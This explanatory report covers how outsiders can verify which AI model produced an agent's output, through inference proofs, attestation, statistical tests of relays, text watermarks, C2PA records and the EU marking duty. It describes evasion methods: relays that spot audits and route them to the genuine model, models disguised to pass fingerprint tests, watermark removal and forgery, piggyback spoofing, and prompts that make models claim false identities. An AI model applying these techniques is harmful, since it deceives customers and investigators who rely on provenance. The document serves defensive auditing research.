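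These systems require one exact result, which ordinary AI chips don't provide. The chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests they are processing together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts models to whole-number arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the converted model's preferred next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. On two newer Qwen models, though, the conversion changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than two points. Customers would still be using and checking the converted model, which differs slightly from the original.

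### Proving times and costs in 2026

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. Measurements of older systems supported this view. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Two systems published in November, Sable and Anthropic's open-source FlashProve, were much faster.

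| System | Model | Amount proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 s |
| DeepProve, on an ordinary processor | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| Sable, on one AI chip | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| Sable, on one AI chip | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s |
| FlashProve, on one AI chip | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 221 s |

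Llama 4 Maverick has about 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof hides the weights and is about 18.8 MB. The developers also proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But by default, each proof covers only the single token that follows the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser rule. FlashProve also can't detect a provider that cuts a reply short or interferes with the random choices a model makes between likely words.

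Sable proves a complete reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops. Each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so Sable suits open models. The proof of 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

At public prices for renting the chip, that proof costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. A company could easily afford to prove the text of one report to the utility. If the search for the flaw used 10 million tokens, proving all of it at the same rate would cost about $156 and take one chip 63 hours. That might be worthwhile for an important finding, but not for everyday use. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives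 an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A provider that proved every answer would need dozens of times as many chips, so in 2026 it makes sense to prove only selected answers.

Proving a random sample of the calculation would take less computation than proving all of it. Song proposes this for models running on their usual software, with no conversion to whole numbers. If a provider cheats on half of the work, one random check has a 50% chance of missing it, and the chance that 105 checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts to produce a lucky proof, a provider would have only about a one in two trillion chance of success. However, under the default settings, a provider could skip slightly less than half of the work on every answer and still pass. The design is also at an early stage, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

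This kind of proof shows that the committed model gives the answer, but not who ran it or on which machine. It also does not protect against an intruder who asks the model to repeat a false report.

### Which models outsiders can check today

Tinfoil offers the most complete attestation for open models, since its customers can check the exact weights on every request. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to every answer from its encrypted service. Cohere's documentation lists measurements of the firmware, the system software, the program that runs the model and the AI chip, but no hash of the weights. Without one, a customer can confirm which software is running but not which version of the model.

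An operator can also set up its own attestation for an open model, using enclave services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list. Commercial proofs may follow. The company Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, with early results on a single H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

None of this yet lets outsiders check a leading closed model. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2026 that people using a model today can't verify that its answers come from the model the developer names. It demonstrated FlashProve on an open model from Meta rather than on Claude. The company called the work "intermediate progress", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. If the message to the utility names a Claude or GPT model, the duty officer can take the operator's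 word or look for evidence in the model's answers.

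## Testing which model is answering when the provider offers no proof

The two-person consultancy that rents a model for its agent may know no more about the model than the water utility does. Some customers buy access, often at a discount, through a relay, a reseller that forwards their requests to models run by larger companies. If the relay secretly used a cheaper model, the consultancy would mistakenly tell the utility, in good faith, that a Claude model had found the flaw. If the relay offers no attestation, the consultancy can only send questions and study the answers, which is weaker evidence.

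### Asking the model what it is

Models are unreliable about their own identity. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and suggests they learned this from training text in which the best-known companies' models appear often. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial conversations to test whether models keep to one identity, found that models claiming a false maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The wording of the question also matters. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model became confused when researchers asked which version of Claude it was.

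A model's wrong answer about its own identity is weak evidence of substitution. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64 percent of new conversations. A right answer is equally weak evidence that the model is genuine, because a relay can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions hidden from the customer, that tells the model what to call itself. Every substitute that Tian tested with such a prompt claimed to be the model the customer had paid for.

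A model can also pick up another model's style from earlier replies in a conversation. Tian had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the first four replies of a conversation and a cheaper model write the rest. A program trained to recognise models by their writing detected DeepSeek's model 97 percent of the time when it wrote the whole conversation, but 72 percent of the time when it took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which comes from the same developer as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87 to 54 percent. When Tian rewrote the earlier replies in a third model's style, the substitutes' writing became more like that model's instead, so they were copying style rather than content.

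Relays have a financial reason to switch models partway through a conversation. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the later replies cost the most. In Tian's data, switching after the fourth of eight replies cut the bill by 52 to 61 percent.

### Two ways to test the answers

An equality test compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the genuine model to see whether one model could plausibly have produced both. A fingerprint test looks for a pattern unique to one model, and can sometimes identify which model the provider has substituted.

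Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced the usual form of the first kind of test in *Model Equality Testing*. They had each source continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts, about ten times per extract. A program then compared pairs of continuations of the same extract and counted the positions where their tokens matched. If both sources run the same model, two continuations from different sources should match about as often as two from the same source.

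Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas identical sources would give about 0. To find out whether a 6 could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two new piles and count how often the statistic is 6 or more.

In simulations, this test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed measurably from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Some differed from Meta's version more than an entirely different model would have.

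### Favourite numbers as a fingerprint

Language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner's method, published in July 2026, turns these habits into a test:

1. Ask for one word, such as a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Bruckner used ten such questions in four languages, which makes 40 prompts.
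2. Send each prompt 30 times (15 for the most expensive models), with any step-by-step reasoning switched off.
3. Tidy the answers, so that "47" and "47." count as the same.
4. Calculate the share of each answer. If 24 of 30 answers are 47, its share is 80 percent.
5. Compare these shares with shares from a service that certainly runs the genuine model, usually the developer's own. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sources have no answer in common.
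6. Average this distance over all the prompts, and accept the service's claim if the average is below a threshold.

Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for $34.44. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, the test rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and accepted 7.3 percent of impostors. With only eight prompts, or about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6 percent.

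Real audits are harder because the genuine and suspect answers usually come from different companies' machines. The median distance between two providers of the same model was 0.227, and in 10 of 34 comparisons the providers differed more than some pairs of unrelated models. Bruckner also left out models whose reasoning can't be turned off, which by late 2026 include some leading ones.

Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, gave answers surprisingly close to those of an open Qwen model. The distance between them was only 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner treats this as a statistical finding rather than an accusation.

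### A small example with a test statistic

A distance doesn't show how easily chance could have produced it. In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, applied a standard chi-squared test to the same kind of data, which does. Suppose the consultancy asks both the developer's own service and its relay for a random number 50 times, with these invented results:

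| Answer | Developer's service | Relay | Expected from each if the model is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| 42 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Anything else | 10 | 12 | 11 |

The expected number is the average of the two counts. For each count, the consultancy subtracts the expected number, squares the result and divides by the expected number. It then adds up all six values:

- 47: 36/24 + 36/24 = 3.00
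- 42: 25/15 + 25/15 = 3.33
- anything else: 1/11 + 1/11 = 0.18

The total is about 6.5. If both services ran the same model in the same way, a total at least this large would occur about 3.8 percent of the time. A tester who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would flag the relay, but one who accepts only 1 percent would not, because that requires a total above 9.2. The probability that the relay is honest also depends on how common dishonest relays are, so the 3.8 percent should not be read as that probability.

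More questions would give a clearer answer. Miao and colleagues ask five questions 50 times each and combine the results. They tested this on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, covering all 240 ways to substitute one model for another. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5 percent of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Collecting the genuine answers cost up to 96 cents more, but testers can reuse them. The researchers already knew which model each service was running, so the results measure the test's accuracy, not the honesty of relays.

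### What audits of resellers found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They audited three of them, chosen partly for their popularity. Each sold eight models, making 24 services. Eleven of these (45.83 percent) failed a fingerprint test called LLMmap, and three more matched the right model only loosely. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

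Two of the 11 failures don't look like fraud, because the best match was a more expensive model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a reseller would have little reason to supply. Zhang and colleagues also tried both tests on six services they had set up themselves, three running the advertised model and three running a substitute. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine samples and missed 5 percent of substitutions, compared with 4.67 percent and 18.67 percent for the equality test. Those error rates are too low to explain 11 failures in 24, so at least some of the resellers' services probably ran something other than the advertised model.

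A newer audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that sold one or both of two late-2026 models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It used factual questions that the genuine model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results from the official service, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the gap between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found that price did not predict how much accuracy a reseller's model lost.

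Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later. Of 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a flag, so a single audit is a poor predictor of next month's results. They also stress that their comparison can't identify which model ran, because changed instructions or settings can lower a genuine model's score too.

### Honest providers that change their settings

Those changes are a problem for every test described so far. Miao and colleagues changed the settings of four models in up to 26 ways without replacing any of them. Even some minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on answer length, made honest services fail often. After larger changes, GPT-6 Sol failed every audit.

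Hidden instructions may be common. For identical requests, five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. A long hidden prompt would explain the difference, but so would a relay overstating its token count.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in services that sell coding agents, where the provider may legitimately choose the system prompt, the reasoning mode and the precision of the weights. The researchers ran one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine permitted configurations and applied six existing tests. Each test wrongly flagged the honest provider in at least one configuration. Three of them, including the equality test of Gao and colleagues, did so in every audit of a service with reasoning switched off.

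Larger samples make this worse, because changing the settings alters the answers, and a test is more likely to detect the difference when it has more answers to compare. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default configuration, quadrupling the sample raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7 to 37.0 percent. A more forgiving threshold would not have helped, since some permitted settings changed the agent's behaviour more than some forbidden substitutes did.

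The proposed remedy is to make the permitted configurations part of the claim. The tester collects genuine answers in each configuration and rejects the claim only if the service fails against all of them. A service with reasoning switched off fails against the default but passes against the configuration that matches it. In all 18 experimental settings, the rate of false accusations was compatible with the 5 percent limit, and the method separated substitutes from honest services far better than the older tests did. It had the most trouble with substitutes made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative.

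Where there is a contract, the provider and customer also have to agree beforehand on how much the provider may compress the model, because no statistical test can decide where that line should be. Lu and colleagues, for example, allowed official versions with 8-bit weights and treated a 4-bit version as a substitute.

A long conversation can have the same effect as a change of settings. When Tian compared models' answers late in a conversation with their answers in new ones, the random-number test wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28 percent of cases. To address this, Tian sends the same conversation to the official service and checks whether the relay's reply stands out among the official replies. Across two closed models, this method wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of conversations with the genuine model and caught 81 percent of substitutes after four replies. Each audit of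 Sonnet cost about 45 cents.

### Substituting some requests and spotting the test

A relay may send only a small share of requests to a substitute model. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this the hard and economically relevant case, because the relay saves money while most of its answers remain genuine.

If a relay sends a random tenth of its requests to a substitute model, the share of each answer shifts only a tenth as far as it would with full substitution. The chi-squared statistic depends on the square of that shift, so the consultancy would need about 100 times as many requests, or 25,000 instead of 250, to have the same chance of detecting the substitution. It would also need a larger genuine sample. At the prices Miao and colleagues paid, the 25,000 requests would cost only 30 cents to $4.80, but a test this sensitive would also react to tiny, harmless differences in settings.

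Substitution is easier to detect when it affects a larger share of requests. With their smallest sample, Lu and colleagues caught between 88 and 100 percent of providers that used a substitute model for half of their traffic, depending on the model, and between 71 and 100 percent of those that did so for about a quarter. Miao and colleagues could also estimate the share. In simulations with 500 answers to each question, their typical error was below two percentage points, as long as the relay used the substitute for the same share of every kind of request.

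A relay that recognises test questions can avoid detection by sending them to the genuine model. Bruckner argues that requests for a random number look like everyday traffic and that testers can reword them endlessly, but did not check whether rewording hides the test. Tian's results suggest that relays can recognise tests, since a simple program trained on several kinds of test question recognised 98 percent of them and mistook only 1 percent of real users' requests for tests.

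Lu and colleagues found that if a provider answered half of the separate test questions with the genuine model, their chance of catching the 4-bit version of Qwen fell to 15 percent. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by using ordinary work. When Lu and colleagues drew their audit tasks from real bug reports in the same projects that other customers were working on, a program that tried to pick out the audits did barely better than guessing.

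### Models that imitate a fingerprint

A provider can also alter a cheap model so that it passes for an expensive one. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) disguised three small models as larger ones from the same families. The disguised models passed the LLMmap fingerprint test 76 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 12 percent before.

The three disguised models passed the equality test 23 to 60 percent of the time. Two of them had already passed it at least a third of the time without a disguise, so the imitation added only 7 to 17 percentage points. Disguising a model as one from a different family mostly failed against both tests. The experiment shows that a published fingerprint test is weak evidence when the provider has prepared for it. It doesn't show how well a provider could imitate a current leading model, because all the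 models tested were small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### False accusations when testing many services

Publishing the names of relays that fail a test is risky even if the test's false alarm rate is only 1 percent. Suppose a consumer group tests 50 relays, all of them honest. The chance that every relay passes is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent, so the group has a 39.5 percent chance of falsely accusing at least one. With Bruckner's error rate of 7.3 percent, it should expect to falsely accuse three or four.

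The group can restore a 1 percent risk for the whole survey by dividing the 1 percent limit for each relay by 50, which gives each relay a 0.02 percent chance of a false alarm. In the example with random numbers, the total would then have to exceed 17.0 instead of 9.2, and the group would miss more real substitutions unless it also asked more questions. It could instead retest every relay that fails. If the two tests are independent, the chance of two false alarms would be 0.01 percent for each relay, or about 0.5 percent across all 50. However, retesting doesn't help an honest relay that fails because of an unusual system prompt, since the prompt will still be there.

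The same arithmetic applies to the published audits. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, which Gao and colleagues used in their simulations, 31 faithful services would produce one or two failures on average. Eleven failures are far too many to be chance, but one or two of them might be. False alarms also accumulate when a single service is checked often. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating brief checks as often as daily. With daily checks and a 1 percent false alarm rate, an honest service would fail three or four times a year.

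### What a pass supports

Suppose the consultancy believes that 30 percent of relays substitute models, and its own relay passes an equality test. At the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, an honest relay passes 95.3 percent of the time and a dishonest one 18.7 percent. The pass therefore raises the probability that the relay is honest from 70 to about 92 percent. But if every dishonest relay detected the test and answered it with the genuine model, a pass would leave the probability at about 70 percent.

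The consultancy can reasonably say that the answers it tested were consistent with the advertised model, but not that the model answered last week's requests or will answer tomorrow's.

A pass is also weak evidence of how the provider runs the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues audited, but it answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84 percent on Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) notes that existing audits don't let customers check how much reasoning a relay applies.

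These tests are even less useful to the utility. Its duty officer could send the agent a few hundred requests for random numbers, but the agent's instructions and history would affect the answers, and an intruder could forward the requests to the model it claimed to be using. Even if the agent passed without forwarding them, the result would not identify its operator, since an intruder who rents a genuine Claude model would pass as easily as Anthropic.

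## Marking an agent's output with watermarks and provenance records

The duty officer can question an agent only while it is available, but its report may last much longer. She might forward the report to a contractor who pastes half of it into a repair ticket, and a month later an investigator may want to know which model wrote it. A model's natural style is weak evidence, so developers have begun to add marks deliberately. A watermark is a statistical signal in the output itself, so it is copied along with the text or image. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, listing who or what made the file and how it was changed.

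### A secret pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The simplest kind of text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, slightly changes the odds:

1. The developer creates a secret key.
2. Before each new token, the software combines the key with the token just written and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into two halves. A different preceding token gives a different division.
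3. The software raises the probabilities of the tokens in one half, the favoured half, and then picks as usual.
4. A detector with the same key recreates each division and counts how many tokens of the text are in the favoured half.

Suppose the software doubles the weight of every favoured token. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is favoured, its probability rises from 50 to 67 percent. The effect is much smaller when one word is nearly certain. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If that word starts with a probability of 99 percent, favouring every alternative lowers it only to 98 percent. The signal therefore comes mostly from places where the choice of word hardly matters, and computer code and factual lists have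 fewer of them.

Now suppose that a report to the utility is 200 tokens long and the detector finds 130 of them in the favoured half. Text written without the key should have about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07. The usual test score is

*z* = (130 − 100) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.2

and unmarked text would score this high by luck about once in 90,000 times.

That figure assumes each token is independent. If a report repeats one phrase ten times, a pair of words that matches the watermark by chance is counted ten times, so a well-designed detector counts each distinct pair only once. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) mentions concerns about false alarms on repetitive code and configuration files.

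### Short texts and rewritten ones

The score falls quickly if someone shortens or rewrites the report.

| What the detector receives | Tokens | In the favoured half | *z* | Chance in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original report | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Its first 60 tokens | 60 | 39 | 2.3 | 1 in 100 |
| The report with a quarter of its tokens replaced | 200 | 117 | 2.4 | 1 in 120 |
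| The same edit, if each division depends on four preceding tokens | 200 | 107 | 1.0 | 1 in 6 |
| A complete rewrite | 200 | 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Replacing a token damages the pattern at that token and at the next one, whose division depends on it. A token remains part of the pattern only if neither it nor the token before it has changed, which is true of 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent, of the tokens. The surplus of 30 then shrinks to about 17. If the division depends on four preceding tokens, only 24 percent of the pattern survives. Developers may still prefer to use four, since an outsider trying to learn the pattern would have to work through far more combinations.

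OpenAI's text watermark is much harder to detect after someone edits the text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that the detector catches about 80 percent of marked 200-token passages when OpenAI aims for a false alarm rate of 1 percent. If 100 of 1,000 passages of that length were marked, the detector would flag 80 of them and 9 unmarked passages, so about 90 percent of its flags would be correct. If someone had changed a quarter of the words in every marked passage, the detector would flag 17 of them and the same 9 unmarked passages, so only about 65 percent of its flags would be correct.

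### How SynthID-Text leaves the odds alone

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company described in *Nature* in 2024, uses the key to settle choices between words that the model was already likely to pick. Suppose the next word is "grey" with a probability of 70 percent and "overcast" with a probability of 30 percent. A simplified version works like this:

1. The software draws two candidates at random, using the model's own probabilities.
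2. The key and the last few tokens give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a random choice settles ties.

Both candidates are "grey" 49 percent of the time, both are "overcast" 9 percent of the time, and the draw is mixed in the other 42 percent. Across many contexts, the scores favor each word equally often, so "grey" wins half of the mixed draws. Its total is 49 + 21 = 70 percent, the same as without a watermark.

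The detector can still find a pattern. In a mixed draw, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both words do. Overall, about 60.5 percent of the words in marked text would score 1, compared with 50 percent in other text. With a word like "Mathematica", the draw is almost never mixed, so the figure drops to 50.5 percent. The real system holds a knockout tournament with more candidates and new scores in every round, which gives the detector more evidence per word.

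Before publishing the watermarking method, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared ratings across nearly 20 million responses. Anthropic notes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates showed no statistically significant difference. The trial was good evidence that the watermark doesn't spoil the writing, but it wasn't designed to test whether anyone could forge the watermark.

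Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic traces this family of methods to a proposal Scott Aaronson made in 2022. InfoQ describes the watermark as favouring half of the vocabulary, which doesn't match Anthropic's account.

### Whose text carries a mark in late 2026

| Source of the text | Does it carry a mark? | Who can run the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, worldwide, including through cloud companies | Yes, for every model on Anthropic's list | Regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some others, on application |
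| ChatGPT and Codex | For eligible users in the EU, under a plan announced on 5 October | Researchers first |
| OpenAI's models, rented through its API | Only if the customer opts in | Researchers first |
| Gemini | Yes, with SynthID-Text, at least in some products | Google's public detector takes images, video and audio |

The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which also says that six older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says OpenAI's system is called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. In November, Timewell (2026) could not confirm whether the watermark had reached individual ChatGPT users.

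Anthropic's list of eligible organisations does not include the water utility, so the officer would probably have to ask the police or a regulator to check a report for her. Developers have reason to restrict access because anyone with the key could write text that passes the test. Even without the key, someone with unlimited use of a detector could keep adjusting a false report until it passed.

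If the check succeeds, the officer learns that Claude was probably involved in the text at some stage. She learns nothing about the operator, because the mark is the same for every customer and contains no information about the user, organisation or conversation. Reports from Anthropic, the two-person consultancy and an intruder with a subscription would all carry it. If July's false tip to the Philadelphia police had been long enough and had carried a mark, the police could have linked it to Claude but not to whoever was running it.

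The mark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. If an intruder asks Claude to repeat a false report word for word, it has no choices to make and leaves little or no mark. In this respect, a watermark is better evidence than a receipt signed inside an enclave, which would be valid for the copied report. But the intruder could write the report in another language and ask Claude to translate it. Claude would then choose every word, and the translation would carry a full watermark.

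### Removal and forgery

People might remove a watermark to hide that they used a model, and doing so isn't difficult. InfoQ reports that a free removal tool gathered thousands of stars on GitHub in less than a day, and that translating or repeatedly paraphrasing a text severely weakens the signal. This matters a great deal to a newspaper trying to detect machine-written propaganda, but much less to the utility, because an honest sender wants the mark to survive and the officer should infer very little from its absence. A report may lack a mark because a person wrote it or just because it is short.

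Forgery makes someone else's text look like the model's, and it is the more serious failure when a watermark is used to prove identity. If the officer trusted watermarks, an intruder who could forge one would benefit from the model's reputation for findings that are usually right.

One way to forge a mark is to collect many marked answers, work out which words the key tends to favour in which contexts, and then write with those words. *MarkSec* (2026), a framework for testing attacks on watermarks, treats forgery as usually following this kind of theft. In 2024 Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported forging and removing marks with an average success rate above 80 percent, after spending less than $50 on queries. They attacked research schemes on small open models, so their results may not carry over to Claude or ChatGPT.

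An intruder can also change a few words in a genuine marked report without knowing the key. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. If the intruder replaced a four-token telephone number in the 200-token report with their own, the score would fall only from 4.2 to about 4.1. The detector would still find the model's mark, and the officer would call the intruder.

This is hard to prevent because developers want the watermark to survive ordinary editing, and the detector can't distinguish honest corrections from hostile edits. One approach ties the watermark to the text's meaning, so that it survives rewording but disappears when the meaning changes. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), an early version relied on a general-purpose program for comparing meanings, which often missed edits that changed the meaning greatly with only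 a few words. Later researchers trained such a program specifically to detect these edits. *DualGuard* (2025) uses two streams of marks and aims to detect harmful insertions and trace their source. A changed telephone number would be particularly hard for any meaning-based method to detect, since one number reads much like another.

### Marks that anyone can check

With the watermarks described so far, whoever can check a mark with the key can also make one. Digital signatures don't have this problem, and researchers have tried to hide them in the choice of words:

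1. The model writes a passage, and the software signs its hash with a private key.
2. The signature is a string of zeros and ones. As the model continues writing, the software tries several wordings for each short group of tokens and keeps one whose hash ends in the next digit of the signature.
3. A reader hashes the same groups, recovers the signature and checks it against the passage with the public key.

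Checking a signature requires no secret, so a developer could publish the detector without helping forgers. But an Ed25519 signature has 512 bits, so at one bit for every four tokens it needs 2,048 tokens of text, ten times the length of the example report. Changing a single word of the signed passage also makes the check fail, which would protect the telephone number but makes the mark useless for tracing edited text.

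*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) raises two further objections to Bileve, a design with embedded signatures. Embedding the signature distorts the writing, and the signature covers the model's internal token numbers instead of the text the reader receives. The paper proposes Cocktail, a system that puts two signals into every token. One is meant to survive editing, and the other is meant to break when someone tampers with the text. If a detector finds the first signal but not the second, the text probably came from the model and somebody has changed it since. The utility would then have good reason to look up the company's telephone number elsewhere.

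### Signed records on files

If the agent sends a file, such as a diagram of the pump controller, its software can attach an ordinary signature. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, specifies how to do this. Its records, also called Content Credentials, contain a hash of the file's content and statements about the file, such as "an AI model generated this image". The company behind the software or camera usually signs the record, and the person using it seldom does. Anthropic signs the record for a diagram that Claude makes.

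Suppose the consultancy crops the diagram before sending it:

1. Claude's software creates the image and attaches a record with the image's hash and Anthropic's signature.
2. The consultancy opens the image in an editing program that supports the standard and crops it.
3. The program attaches a second record, which contains the hash of the cropped image, lists the crop, and refers to the first record by its hash. The program's maker signs it.
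4. The utility's software compares the file with the hash in the second record, checks the second signature, and then checks the first record and Anthropic's signature on it.

If someone alters the cropped image without adding a record, its hash no longer matches and the fourth step fails. The utility can confirm that Anthropic signed a record for an earlier image, but it can't see what the consultancy cropped out unless it also has that image. It has to trust the editing program for the crop.

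The officer can check these records herself, which she can't do with the text watermark. Anthropic offers a free tool for reading its own records, and any other program that supports C2PA can read them too.

A record is also much easier to lose than a watermark. It can be removed by a screenshot, a file conversion, or a website that strips such data from uploads, and the file then looks like one that never had a record. Several companies therefore also put an invisible watermark into the image itself. OpenAI says on a help page that such a watermark may survive more changes but generally provides less context, and recommends using both where possible. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID, according to PPC Land. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector that also recognises marks on files from partners including OpenAI and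 NVIDIA.

A valid record shows who signed the statements and that the file hasn't changed since, but the statements may be false. An intruder could display a fake control panel on a screen, photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures, and get a valid record of a real photograph. The intruder could also remove Anthropic's record from a diagram and sign a new one under the name of a company set up for the purpose. The officer therefore has to check the signer's name as carefully as she would a web address.

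### Plain text and live messages

C2PA works best for files with a place to store extra data, which plain-text messages lack. Recent versions of the standard describe how to add a record to text as invisible characters, but many programs delete such characters, and retyping the text removes them. Claude's text contains no hidden characters of this kind. The standard also doesn't establish who is at the other end of a live exchange between agents, so the agents still need signed requests or a login for that.

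A model provider could sign each plain-text reply. The signature would cover the text, the model's name and the time, and the consultancy could forward it with the report. Anyone with the provider's public key could then confirm that the provider had returned exactly this text under that model's name, even years later and without the consultancy's cooperation. They would still have to trust the provider about which model ran, and they wouldn't know who made the request or what it said.

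Anthropic lists only two marking methods, watermarks in text and signed records on files, so its signature is available for files such as diagrams but not for ordinary text replies. The consultancy could ask Claude to turn the report into an image, which would carry a signed record. But the record would show only that Claude had made or processed the file, so an intruder could get the same kind of record for a false report.

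The company that runs the agent can sign the text. The signed web request already protects the words if the signature covers a digest of the body. The utility should save the whole request, because the signature is lost when somebody pastes the text into an email. A separate signature file sent with the report would be easier to forward. The officer's contractor could check it against the company's published key and learn who is responsible for the report, which a watermark can't show.

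### The European Union's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty covers text, images, audio and video, and applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

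The EU planned to apply the duty to every system from 2 August, but shortly before then an amending law gave providers of existing systems four more months. That period has just ended.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Independent experts complete a code of practice on marking AI output |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes guidelines on Article 50 |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, enters into force |
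| 2 August 2026 | The marking duty begins for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | It begins for systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Deadline in the code for making watermark detectors work together |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the number and date of the amending law, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the change to the timetable.

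The exceptions that matter for agents include source code and output that passes only between machines without any person seeing it. If the utility were in the EU, a long report written for the duty officer would normally need a mark, but an attached program to repair the flaw would not. Neither would a message from the company's agent to the utility's agent, as long as no person read it. A separate part of Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI agent, unless it is obvious. The agent can satisfy that rule without saying whose it is.

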